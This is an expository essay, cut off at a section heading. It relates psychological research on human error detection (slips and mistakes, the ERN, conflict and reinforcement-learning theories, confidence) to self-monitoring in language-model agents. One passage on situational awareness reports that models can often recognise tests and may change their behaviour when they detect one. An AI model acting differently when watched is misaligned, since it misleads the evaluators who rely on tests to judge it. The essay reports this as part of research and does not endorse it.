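# Human error detection and situation awareness as models for self-monitoring in language-model agents

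## What it means to notice one's own error

In the study of human performance, error detection means realising that something has gone wrong in what one is doing. People do this all the time, mostly without help. A typist knows that a finger has hit the wrong key before looking at the screen. A shopper gets home and realises they forgot to buy bread. Psychologists first studied errors in order to prevent them. By 2005, when Blavier, Rouy and colleagues reviewed the field in *Prospective issues for error detection*, many researchers had accepted that not every error can be prevented and had turned to studying how people catch and repair them.

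The same question now arises for language-model agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An error early in a task can spread through everything that follows. An agent that checked its own actions and beliefs during the task (self-monitoring) might stop some of those errors before they affected anyone. Psychology has fairly exact terms for such checking, and most of them fit agents, though imperfectly.

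### Agents and their trajectories

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, based on all the text before it. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a file editor, or a mouse and keyboard, and reading the results. A program called the harness passes the model's requests to the tools and brings the results back. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts the model and harness together as the agent, so a check that catches errors may be in either.

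The ordered record of a run is its trajectory; engineers also say trace or transcript. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write it out formally. Let $g$ be the goal, $o_0$ what the agent sees at the start, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, action and observation at step $i$. The trajectory after step $t$ is then

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

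and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and this record, $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$. Whatever the agent gets wrong at step 3 is therefore part of what it reads before step 4, together with any evidence that it was wrong.

A trajectory can also contain false claims about the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the claim is true only if the database holds a reservation.

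### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason, in a chapter called *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by their relation to intention. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly. In a lapse, the person forgets or leaves out a step they meant to take. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the goal, the error is probably a mistake, which means the plan, or the belief behind it, was wrong.

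Blavier and colleagues illustrate slips, lapses and mistakes with coffee. Someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into the machine where the water should go has made a slip. Someone who forgets that the coffee is ready has had a lapse. Someone who boils the water before pouring it into the machine, believing that this is how to make coffee, has made a mistake, and the boiling will not feel wrong at the time. The classification does not depend on how much harm follows. Reason's medical example of a slip is a physician who prescribes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.

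Language-model agents make errors that resemble human slips and lapses. An agent that types a departure airport into the browser's address bar has made a slip. An agent has a lapse if it notes at the start of a job that it must save a copy of a spreadsheet before editing it, then edits the only copy forty steps later. This is an odd kind of forgetting, because the note is usually still in the trajectory (unless the harness has trimmed it) but no longer affects what the agent does.

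Agents' mistakes often start from a tool result. *Taxi* (2026), a large-scale study of agent runs, used an automated scorer to identify local errors in a sample of 11,760 steps from agents examining code for security flaws. In one family of errors, agents drew conclusions from a failed or empty lookup. For instance, one agent's search found no security patterns, and the agent took this to confirm that the code did not verify integrity. Every action went as intended, but the agent misread "I found nothing" as "there is nothing". Such steps were rare, between 0 and 5.6 per thousand depending on the model, but a single one can determine the conclusion of a whole run.

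Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that some errors are hard to place in a single category. This is harder still with agents, because the only evidence of intention is whatever reasoning the agent wrote down. For example, an agent may send the same tool call twice without changing it, which is another family of errors in *Taxi*. People repeat an action when they wrongly believe they have not yet done it, which is a failure of memory. The agent may have lost track in a similar way, or it may have judged that a second try would work, which would make the error a mistake. This may be why classifications made for agents tend to avoid intention. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by where they appear in the trajectory: in reasoning, in the control of steps, or in action. Some of its labels, such as "action mismatch" and "context miss",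 sound like slip and lapse, but they describe where the failure appears, not what the agent was trying to do.

### How an error comes to light

Detection means realising that an error has occurred, even without knowing what it is. Identification means knowing what the error is. Recovery means undoing its effects, or containing them if they can't be undone. Each can easily occur without the next. A bookkeeper whose columns do not add up has detected an error but may need an hour to identify it. Someone who has sent a letter to the wrong address may know exactly what went wrong but be unable to get the letter back.

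Work on agents uses a coarser division. Duan and colleagues look for three points in each error they annotate in recorded runs: onset, recognition and recovery. Recognition covers both detection and identification, and they record it when the agent either acknowledges the error or takes an action clearly meant to correct it. About a quarter of the recovered errors in their data went away without a point of recognition. In one example, an agent has already established that one product is over budget and that another meets every requirement, but it keeps switching between the two pages, learning nothing new, before it picks the right product. The loop ends without any separate diagnosis of it in the trajectory.

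Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, proposed a scheme for how people detect errors, based on nearly 600 errors from a diary study. Her abstract names three broad modes, and Blavier and colleagues' account of her work adds a fourth, detection by another person.

In action-based detection, a person notices the error from the action itself, before seeing its result. The typist at the start of this section is the standard example. People do this by comparing the action under way with the plan or intention behind it, using sight, hearing and bodily feeling as evidence. Someone who sets out to make coffee but makes tea can't make this comparison until their attention returns to the original intention. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be noticing that a tool call is wrong from the call alone, before any reply arrives.

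Outcome-based detection starts when a result differs from what the person expected. For it to work, the person must have had an expectation, the effect must be perceptible, somebody must be watching for it, and the person must connect the surprise with their own actions. In a variant, people who know their own habits look for their usual error, as many do in January when they check whether they have written last year's date. For an agent, the outcome is the tool's output or a new screenshot.

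Sometimes the environment blocks the next step, which Sellen calls a limiting function. A person with the wrong key, for example, cannot open the door and has to stop and think. Agents encounter these blocks as error messages, such as when they request a file that does not exist. An error message is a weaker block than a locked door because the agent can ignore it and base its next step on a guess.

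In the fourth mode, another person detects the error when the person who made it was watching the wrong thing, could not see the effects, or did not know the field well enough to have clear expectations. For an agent, a user or a second model could do this.

Which of these modes can reveal an error depends on whether it is a slip or a mistake. A slip conflicts with the person's intention, so they can notice it from the action itself or, failing that, may notice it from the outcome. When someone makes a mistake, the action looks right to them because it is the one they intended, so only the outcome, a block or another person can reveal the error.

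A short run from Duan and colleagues' ReInBench dataset illustrates these terms. An agent is looking up a Delta flight. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens Delta at step 8 to resume the query.

This is a slip. Even if the agent mistook the address bar for the departure field, Reason would probably still classify the error as a slip, because he treats the misidentification of objects as a failure of execution. The error began at step 3, and the typing at step 4 only continued it. The agent received an observation after the click at step 3 but typed anyway, so it probably recognized the error from the state of the browser after the typing. That would make the detection outcome-based, though the sequence of steps does not prove it. The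 agent recognized the error two steps after it began and took three more to return to Delta. The recovery is local, in that the agent is back at its query but could still choose the wrong date.

### What the comparison with people offers, and where it may mislead

Human error detection interests people who build agents because it so often needs no prompt. Blavier and colleagues describe the familiar experience of exclaiming, long after the event and without a reminder, that one has signed the wrong paper. They explain this by saying that an intention can persist in memory and come back to mind even after the person believes it fulfilled, which gives the person another chance to compare what they meant to do with what happened. The person notices the error without being given the right answer, as an agent working alone must, because it has no answer key or supervisor. Agents can already do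 this to some extent, since they recovered from a little over half of the errors in ReInBench without outside help.

There are at least three reasons for caution in applying the human findings to agents. The most obvious is that an agent has no body. Typists know they hit a wrong key partly from the feeling in their fingers. An agent feels nothing when it issues a click, so it lacks one of the main sources of action-based error detection in people. Something inside the model may do a similar job, but showing that would take separate evidence from models.

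Reason describes people in the shower who cannot remember whether they have shampooed their hair. An agent can usually check what it has done, because it has a text record of its past actions, but it may not question what that record says. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the paper's illustration, the model corrected the claim that one plus one makes three when it came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting the claim when it was in its own reply. Across 14 open-source models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, moving the error into the model's own reply cut the rate of correct final answers by an average of 64.5%. Those models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in their own replies.

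The third reason is training, which Tsui identifies as the source of this gap. The example answers used to train ordinary chat models are overwhelmingly polished text, and the typical example contains no "wait" or "hold on". Training data for reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before they answer) contain plenty of these phrases, and in those models the gap is small or even reversed. The gap is therefore a poor guide to what all agents do today. The 64.5% also comes from errors that the experimenter planted. On the models' own errors, the same method showed only that they could have caught at least 4.3% to 10.8%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier work on self-correction had not formally explained why producing a piece of text should make its error harder to detect.

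Words like "notice" and "recognise" can also suggest too much. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on what models can represent about themselves and their surroundings, mentions researchers who think apparent self-awareness in a model may be sophisticated pattern recognition. The observable sense that Duan and colleagues use avoids that dispute, because an agent counts as recognising an error when its writing or its next actions show that it has.

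### Situation awareness and "situational awareness"

An agent has to know which box is active to see that "SEA" is in the wrong one. Specialists in human factors, who study people working with machines, call this kind of up-to-date picture "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next.

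AI-safety researchers use almost the same term, "situational awareness", for something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and uses it to mean a model's skill at working out which of its abstract knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances, and at using that knowledge when it chooses actions. The paper warns against confusing this with awareness in philosophy or psychology. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a stricter definition. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that these facts are about itself. As a human parallel to the last condition, a man could know a good deal about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt.

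The literature does not reliably distinguish "situational awareness" from "situation awareness". *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines situational awareness by a model's knowledge of itself, then lists under the same heading SA-Bench, a test of perception, comprehension and projection. Li and colleagues write "situational" where a specialist in human factors would usually write "situation". The meanings overlap a little, since *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* counts a model's knowledge of which interface it is using as part of its situational awareness. But they are mostly independent, because an agent could be certain it was in a benchmark and still mistakenly type the airport code into the address bar.

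Situational awareness, in the AI safety sense, matters to self-monitoring mainly because it may affect test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gathers evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models do so better. The effect on their behaviour is less clear. The same paper cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are in a test, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an expert assessment, states that some models can alter their behaviour when they detect one. If an agent checked its work more carefully whenever it suspected an evaluation, a laboratory would overestimate how many errors the agent catches in ordinary use.

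## Theories of how a system can detect its own errors

An agent that corrects a slip without outside help must first detect it. It is hard to see how it could, because a system that knew the right response would presumably have given it in the first place. The same puzzle arises with people. In experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, people pressed one of several keys as fast as they could. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reports that they made errors on about one trial in twenty and, given enough time, detected 80% to 95% of them.

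Rabbitt and Vyas thought that the information needed to recognize an error arrived after the response had been chosen. They compared the choice to a committee vote in which the chair sometimes announces the result too early, and the remaining votes then show that it was wrong. In support of this, people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed on the screen for longer. People also corrected errors faster than they reported them. In one of Rabbitt's studies, they took about 250 milliseconds on average to press the key they should have pressed, but about 700 to press a separate key that meant "I made an error". In other experiments, some corrections came within 20 milliseconds, so people can evidently correct an error before they know they have made one. Duan and colleagues found that agents also recovered from errors without recognizing them, which may be something similar.

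Evidence that arrives too late to affect an action explains how a system could reach a better judgment than the one it acted on. Theories disagree about how the system turns that evidence into a signal that something went wrong.

### Comparing the action with the intention

In 2004 the most common theory was the comparator. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, known as an efference copy. A separate process compares this copy with the response that the person intended, or that further processing of the stimulus shows to be correct. If $a$ is the response the person made and $a^*$ the correct or intended one, the error signal in its simplest form is

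$$E = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \neq a^* \\ 0 & \text{if } a = a^* \end{cases}$$

One theory holds that the brain detects an error by comparing the response it made with the correct one. Researchers devised it to explain the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain signal at the front of the scalp that peaks within about a tenth of a second after a wrong response. Yeung and colleagues complained that nobody had turned the theory into a computational model, and that its supporters disagreed about whether the comparison happens at the moment of the response or after the brain has settled on a final answer.

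A comparator can catch slips but not mistakes, because in a mistake $a^*$ is wrong too and the two match.

To use a comparator, a system must hold separate records of what it did and what it meant to do. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. At each step, a transformer computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it could write next, and a separate program picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities. A language model probably comes closest to a human typing slip when this random choice produces a wrong token even though the model gave the right one a higher probability. For example, if the right airport code and a wrong one are single tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the program will pick the wrong one three times in ten.

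The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, where the network can also use most of the internal results it computed at the previous one. It therefore has access to both the chosen token and traces of which tokens it had rated as probable, though it may not compare them. If the sampling code always picks the most probable token, the choice always matches the network's top prediction, so a comparator of this kind would detect no mismatch.

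### Conflict between responses

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain works out when it needs to exert more control partly by monitoring conflict. Response conflict is the simultaneous activation of responses that exclude each other, such as pressing the left key and pressing the right one. Yeung and colleagues developed this into a theory of error detection that needs no comparator. They measured conflict as

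$$\text{Conflict} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two responses and $w_{ij}$ is the connection between them, which is negative because each response suppresses the other. With two responses, this comes down to multiplying their activations and scaling the result by the strength of the suppression. A response with negative activation counts as zero.

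The idea was tested in a small simulated network doing the flanker task. In this task, a person presses one key if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S, while ignoring the letters on either side. Random noise sometimes pushed the wrong response over the threshold for responding before the network had finished processing the letters. Processing continued after the error, and the correct response kept gaining activation.

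Suppose that at the moment of the error the wrong response has an activation of 0.9 and the correct one 0.1. With the scaling factor set to 1, conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A little later the wrong response has dropped to 0.6 and the correct one has risen to 0.5, so conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After a correct response, further processing strengthens that response and weakens the wrong one, so conflict falls towards zero. Conflict that grows after a response is therefore a sign of error, and the system can use it without identifying which response was right.

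In the simulation, the difference in conflict between wrong and correct trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, close to the peak of the ERN. The network also reproduced the finding that people show a larger ERN when they make an error on an easy row, such as HHH, than on a confusing one, such as SHS. Every letter in the easy row supports the correct response, so that response recovers faster after the error and conflicts more strongly with the wrong one. The finding seemed to contradict the theory because one might expect more conflict on the confusing row.

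Yeung and colleagues then asked how well a detector would do if it raised an alarm whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold. One version caught 75% of errors and gave false alarms on 4.5% of correct trials. In 1,000 trials, the network made 90 errors and 910 correct responses, so the detector raised 68 true alarms and 41 false ones, which means 38% of its alarms were false. Waiting six processing cycles (about a tenth of a second) before measuring conflict let the ordinary conflict of correct trials die down. The detector could then catch 95% of errors, with fewer than 3% of its alarms false. In Rabbitt's experiments, 7% to 9% of people's alarms were false.

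False alarms would be a bigger problem for agents whose errors are rarer. In *Taxi*, errors caused by misreading a failed lookup occurred in at most 5.6 steps per thousand. At that rate, a detector that caught 75% of these errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the other steps would raise about 4 true alarms and 45 false ones per thousand steps, so about one alarm in twelve would be real.

In a transformer, the competing responses are the possible next tokens, and the product of the two highest token probabilities can serve as a measure of conflict. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 give a product of 0.225, while 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.045. However, a high product doesn't always indicate a risk of error, because competing tokens are often both acceptable, as with "buy" and "purchase".

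Token probabilities capture only conflict before the response. In the flanker simulation, that conflict also occurred on correct trials, and it was conflict after the response that indicated errors. Later text can't change a transformer's probabilities for a token that has already been sampled, because each position takes in only what came before it. The correct answer can gain strength only at later positions, for example if the model keeps reasoning about the question after answering it. Token probabilities alone are therefore better evidence that a choice was hard than that it was wrong. Some agent designs nonetheless include a conflict monitor.

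### Outcomes that are worse than expected

In 2002, Holroyd and Coles, in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that the ERN is a learning signal. They drew on reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from reward and punishment. One part of such a system, the critic, estimates the value $V(s)$ of each situation $s$, meaning how much reward to expect from there on. Whenever something happens, the critic compares its new estimate with its old one. In the usual notation, the temporal-difference error is

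$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A negative $\delta_t$ means that things have just turned out worse than expected. In the theory, dopamine carries this signal to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where it produces the ERN and helps the brain learn which of several competing control systems to trust with the task.

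Holroyd and Coles tested the theory on 15 people who saw pictures and pressed one of two buttons for each, then learned whether they had won or lost a cent. For some pictures, one button always won and the other always lost. At first a person doesn't know which is which, so both buttons have a value of 0. If they press the wrong one, they learn this only from the feedback, when $\delta = -1 - 0 = -1$ (taking $\gamma$ as 1).

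As the person learns, the error signal moves from the feedback to the action. Suppose they now press the right button 80% of the time and have learned that the wrong button is worth −1 cent. When the picture appears, they expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 cents. If they press the wrong button in their hurry, $\delta = -1 - 0.6 = -1.6$ at the moment of the press. They then already expect to lose a cent, so $\delta = -1 - (-1) = 0$ when the feedback arrives.

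The brain signal moved in much the same way. For these pictures, the signal after the press grew during each block of trials relative to the signal after the feedback. For pictures with random feedback, the signal kept occurring after the feedback. The simulation matched the brain signal less well for pictures that were always followed by a win or always by a loss, whichever button people pressed. With practice, the simulated signal for these pictures almost disappeared because the picture alone predicted the result, but people still showed a small signal.

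This theory offers an answer to the puzzle at the start of the section. The system has learned that a particular response to a particular stimulus is bad, and that combination doesn't exist until the response is under way. But Yeung and colleagues pointed out that Holroyd and Coles's simulation of the flanker task gave the model the correctness of each response as an input. *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) filled this gap with a fuller model that made its own errors and detected them as it went, by recognising pairs of stimulus and response with negative value. In this model, larger error signals led to more slowing on later trials, and people's response times showed the same pattern.

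A critic can recognise a bad combination only if it has learned about a similar one, which limits its use to an agent on an unfamiliar website. Most deployed language models don't have a running critic. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, and some methods train a critic alongside the model, but developers usually leave the critic out of the finished product.

A designer could supply part of what is missing by having the agent write down what it expects before each tool call, such as "this search should return at least one file". Without such a note, the model still has an implicit expectation, because it can assign a probability to any text, including a tool's reply. The harness could use this probability to calculate how surprising the reply was. Unlike $\delta$, however, surprise doesn't distinguish an unexpectedly good result from an unexpectedly bad one. And a reply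 like "no matches found" is so common that it may not be surprising even when it means the agent searched in the wrong place.

### Judging one's own choice as another person would

The theories so far explain a signal that accompanies errors. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) instead try to explain how sure people are of their choices, including when they are fairly sure they chose wrongly. They define confidence as the probability that a choice was correct, given the information the system has when it judges that choice.

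They start with a first-order system, which chooses and judges from the same evidence. Let $d$ be the true state of the world, which is equally likely to be right ($d = 1$) or left ($d = -1$). The system receives a noisy signal $x$, normally distributed around $d$ with a variance of 1, and chooses "right" if $x$ is positive and "left" if it is negative. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(d = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

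If $x = 0.3$, the system chooses "right" with a confidence of about 0.65. If $x = -0.3$, it chooses "left" with the same confidence. Its confidence approaches 0.5 as $x$ approaches 0 but never drops below it, because any evidence that favored the other option would already have made the system choose that option. A first-order system therefore cannot judge its own choice to be more likely wrong than right.

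The simplest way for a system to detect its own error is to get more evidence after it chooses. Suppose the system chooses "right" at $x = 0.3$ and then receives a second, independent signal of −1. The total is now −0.7, and its confidence in "right" falls to $1/(1 + e^{1.4})$, or about 0.20. This calculation expresses Rabbitt and Vyas's committee idea mathematically. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, concluded from research on confidence and error monitoring that both rely on processing after the decision.

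Fleming and Daw's own proposal is more general. In a second-order system, the part that judges has a signal of its own, $X_{\text{conf}}$, and can't see the signal behind the choice. But it does see the choice, $a$, and it knows roughly how reliable the chooser is. It is in the same position as one person judging another's answer. With both states equally likely, it reasons that

$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto P(X_{\text{conf}} \mid d) \, P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d)$$

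Suppose both signals have means of +1 or −1, a variance of 1, and independent noise. The chooser selects right, but the evaluative signal is −1, which indicates left.

- If the truth is right, a signal of −1 has a probability density of 0.054, and the chooser says "right" with probability 0.841. The product is 0.0454.
- If the truth is left, the density is 0.399, and the chooser wrongly says "right" with probability 0.159. The product is 0.0633.

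Confidence in the choice is therefore 0.0454 / (0.0454 + 0.0633), or about 0.42, so by the system's estimate the choice was probably an error. The evaluative signal alone would have given a confidence of only 0.12. Including the choice raises the figure because the chooser is right 84% of the time, which makes its choice evidence that the chosen option is correct.

With these numbers, confidence falls below 0.5 when the evaluative signal is less than about −0.83 after a choice of "right" (or more than 0.83 after "left"). The system then catches about 57% of its errors and wrongly flags about 3% of its correct choices. Halving the evaluative signal's standard deviation raises the share of errors caught to about 94%. Fleming and Daw's simulations show that the system detects fewer errors when the two signals share more noise. If the signals are identical, it is a first-order system again and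 detects none.

Asking an agent to recheck its answer helps little if it repeats its original misreading. Running a program's tests or rereading the file should provide a more independent check. A transformer also keeps computing after it writes its answer, and these later activations could carry an evaluation that the answer doesn't reveal. Researchers have since tested this second-order account on two families of open models, Gemma and Qwen.

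An evaluator also has to know how far to trust the chooser. In a later review, Fleming stresses that confidence depends on people's models of the world and of their own minds, which may be inaccurate. In the worked example, if the evaluator believes that the chooser is right 99% of the time instead of 84%, the same signal of −1 gives a confidence of 0.93, and the evaluator misses the error. An agent that trusts its earlier steps too much could overlook good evidence in the same way.

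### Speakers who listen to themselves

Speech is the closest human activity to what a language model does, and researchers on speech errors have had a similar debate. Willem Levelt proposed that speakers monitor themselves with the same comprehension system they use to understand other people. They listen to their own voice, and also to their inner speech before they say it aloud. Monitoring inner speech would explain why people sometimes break off after the first sound of a wrong word, before they could have heard it and reacted. Levelt's monitor is a comparator in which comprehension supplies the record of what the person said.

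Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz argued in 2011 that speakers don't need comprehension to detect their own errors. In their account, a speaker who says "dog" instead of "cat" can detect the error from conflict within speech production, because both words are strongly active at once. They calculated conflict among words and among sounds, using the same idea as in the flanker task. Yeung and colleagues had already suggested that conflict might reveal speech errors.

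Researchers can compare the two accounts by studying people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. If speakers depend on comprehension to catch their errors, patients who understand speech poorly should catch fewer. Nozari and her colleagues found that patients' error detection did not correlate significantly with their comprehension, but did correlate strongly with their ability to produce words, as estimated by the researchers' model of speech production. This is good evidence that people can detect speech errors without relying on comprehension, although healthy speakers may still use both routes.

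A transformer has Levelt's loop almost by construction, since everything it writes becomes part of what it reads. An agent that reasons in writing before it acts also has a kind of inner speech, in which it can catch an error before it sends a tool call. But the same network writes and reads the text, so it is likely to read with the same false beliefs it wrote with. The chat models in Tsui's experiment also caught errors less readily in their own replies than in a user's message, which suggests that a model doesn't simply read its own words as it reads anyone else's.

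### How to tell the theories apart

The example of conflict also shows how the comparator and conflict theories differ. When conflict reaches 0.30, the wrong response is still ahead, by 0.6 to 0.5. A comparator that takes the leading response as the correct one would find no mismatch yet. Yeung and colleagues argue that the ERN starts while the wrong response is still ahead, which favours the conflict theory. They accept that supporters of the comparator theory could let partial evidence trigger a mismatch, but think this would bring that theory much closer to their own.

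The dispute between the conflict and reinforcement-learning theories is harder to settle. Holroyd and colleagues note that both theories have reproduced the same ERN recordings from the flanker task, so a good fit to those recordings doesn't favor either one. The conflict theory can't yet explain why negative feedback produces a signal like the ERN even when the person has made no response. The reinforcement-learning theory doesn't predict that the brain region associated with the ERN will also be active when people respond correctly on a difficult trial.

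The most useful tests would separate conflict from bad outcomes. Two equally good options that compete strongly should produce conflict but no negative prediction error, while a response that has no strong rival and turns out badly should produce a negative prediction error but no conflict. Both theories could also be right, with conflict signaling the error and reinforcement learning using that signal to improve later choices, as Yeung and colleagues suggest.

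The second-order theory predicts that acting should change how well people judge themselves, because the action is itself evidence. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment with anagrams in which people rated their confidence either before or after deciding whether a word was the solution. Those who decided first were better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. The theory also predicts lower confidence after a decision, and confidence was lower in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement in distinguishing right from wrong answers counts against a purely first-order system. It is weaker evidence against a system that keeps gathering evidence after it decides, because the people who decided first may also have had longer to think.

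Some of these comparisons are easier to make in a language model than in a brain, because a researcher can change the model's answer without changing anything before it. If the researcher replaces a correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave a low probability, a comparator should detect the mismatch. If the model itself wrote the wrong answer because it was the most probable one, a comparator should detect no mismatch, but a second-order evaluator with independent information might still assign the answer low confidence. A question with two equally good answers would test whether a supposed error signal only measures conflict.

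Even a clear result would not settle what counts as a response for a language-model agent. Yeung and Summerfield warn that research on confidence and error monitoring has concentrated on simple, discrete decisions. A key press is one such decision, but an agent's tool call may contain hundreds of tokens and belong to a plan made fifty steps earlier. Conflict over one of those tokens may reveal very little about whether the plan is sound.

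## Laboratory experiments on people

Most experiments on how people catch their own errors use tasks in which each decision takes less than a second. A letter or a colour appears, the participant presses a key, and the next trial begins. Rabbitt's choice experiments of 1966 are the usual starting point. Without feedback, his participants corrected their errors so quickly that they had little time to see the result of the wrong key press before starting the right one. They also responded more slowly just after an error.

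Key presses reveal only the errors that somebody corrects or reports. Researchers can measure the ERN without asking the person to do anything about the error. Michael Falkenstein and his colleagues described it in 1991 as the error negativity, and William Gehring's group described it again in 1993 under its present name. Both groups used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. The recording from one trial is mostly noise, so researchers line up many trials at the moment of the response and average them. If $\bar{V}_{\text{error}}(t)$ and $\bar{V}_{\text{correct}}(t)$ are the average voltages $t$ milliseconds after wrong and correct responses, the quantity of interest is

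$$D(t) = \bar{V}_{\text{error}}(t) - \bar{V}_{\text{correct}}(t)$$

The ERN appears as a sharp dip in $D(t)$ that reaches its lowest point at roughly 80 milliseconds. Falkenstein's group also found the error positivity (Pe), a slower rise between about 200 and 500 milliseconds, further back on the head.

Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, point out that the dip can begin with the first muscle activity of the wrong response, before the person could have felt or seen what they did. Researchers have found it after errors of the hand, foot and eye, and also after responses whose only fault was being too late, when there was nothing left to correct. It is smaller when people are short of sleep, in a hurry or looking at degraded stimuli, conditions that probably leave them with a poorer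 idea of which response was right.

### Errors that people do not notice

Falkenstein's group suggested that the ERN might arise without consciousness and that the Pe reflected conscious evaluation of the error. To test this, researchers needed errors that people fail to notice, but people nearly always notice when they press the wrong key. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues therefore studied eye movements.

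Fifteen students looked at the centre of a screen with four squares around it. A white circle flashed in one square, and the student had to look at the opposite square as fast as possible. A sudden flash draws the eyes, so people often glance at it first. A second after the flash, a cross marked the correct place, and students pressed the space bar if they thought they had first looked the wrong way. An eye tracker recorded their actual eye movements. On half the trials, the correct square brightened briefly before the circle flashed, which surprisingly makes errors more common.

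The students noticed only about 40% of their errors.

| | Noticed errors | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Time before the eyes turned back | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| ERN | Present | Present, no reliable difference in size |
| Pe | Large | Much smaller |
| Response time on the next correct trial (average for all correct trials: 323 ms) | 349 ms | 321 ms |

Students turned their eyes back after about 97% of the errors, and did so sooner when they hadn't noticed the error. Correction evidently didn't depend on noticing, which fits Rabbitt's finding that people correct errors faster than they report them. Students reported an error they had not made on only 1.5% of trials, so they were not pressing the space bar at random.

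The students had to wait for the cross before answering, and it came about 800 milliseconds after a typical wrong eye movement, so they may have briefly noticed some of the "unnoticed" errors and then forgotten them. A comparison of 15 people could also miss a modest difference in the ERN. However, the unnoticed errors were smaller eye movements, and several earlier studies had found smaller ERNs after smaller errors, so if anything their size made a full-sized ERN less likely.

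Scheffers and Coles (2000) had found evidence for the opposite view. They gave people a flanker task with faint letters and asked them to rate each response from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". The ERN varied with the ratings, whether or not the response was actually right. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues replied that someone who misreads a faint letter lacks the information needed to recognise the error, so the ERN and the person's judgement will both be wrong even if neither depends on the other. In the eye-movement task, people always knew where they should look. This seems a good answer, but it did not end the dispute. Some later experiments found a larger ERN after reported errors than after unreported ones, and others found no difference. The Pe was consistently larger after reported errors.

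Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, tested the reverse, whether people can notice an error that produces no ERN. Participants did a flanker task with three keys. The outer letters always belonged to a different key from the central letter, and participants knew that pressing the key for the outer letters was always an error. On a third of trials, a mask hid the central letter from the start, so participants couldn't know the right answer but could still know they were wrong if they pressed the key for the outer letters. After every response, they pressed another key to report "correct", "error" or "don't know".

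The main analysis covers only the 21 of 33 participants who reported more than 40% of these errors. These participants reported 82% of the errors when the central letter was hidden and 84% when it was visible. With the letter visible, the errors produced an ERN of −1.25 microvolts and a Pe of 2.75 microvolts. With the letter hidden, the Pe was 2.43 microvolts, but the difference in the ERN window was −0.08 microvolts, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

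The baseline is the weak point because the hidden-letter trials had no known correct responses to subtract, so Dumsky and colleagues used those from trials that showed the letter for 133 milliseconds. When they instead used correct responses from trials that showed it for 250 milliseconds, they found a significant difference of −0.55 microvolts, which they attribute to a difference between the two sets of correct trials. Comparing responses within the hidden-letter trials avoids this problem, and in that comparison known errors produced no larger ERN than pure guesses.

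Evidence from brain damage also suggests that people can report errors without a normal early signal. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, studied seven patients with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The patients' rapid error monitoring was impaired, but they could still say aloud when they had made an error. The sample is small, but together with the masking experiment it is evidence against the ERN being necessary for noticing an error. People can apparently also notice an error because it breaks a rule, without knowing what they should have done instead. An agent could do the same by checking its output against a stated constraint, such as a budget.

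### Neurons that signal errors

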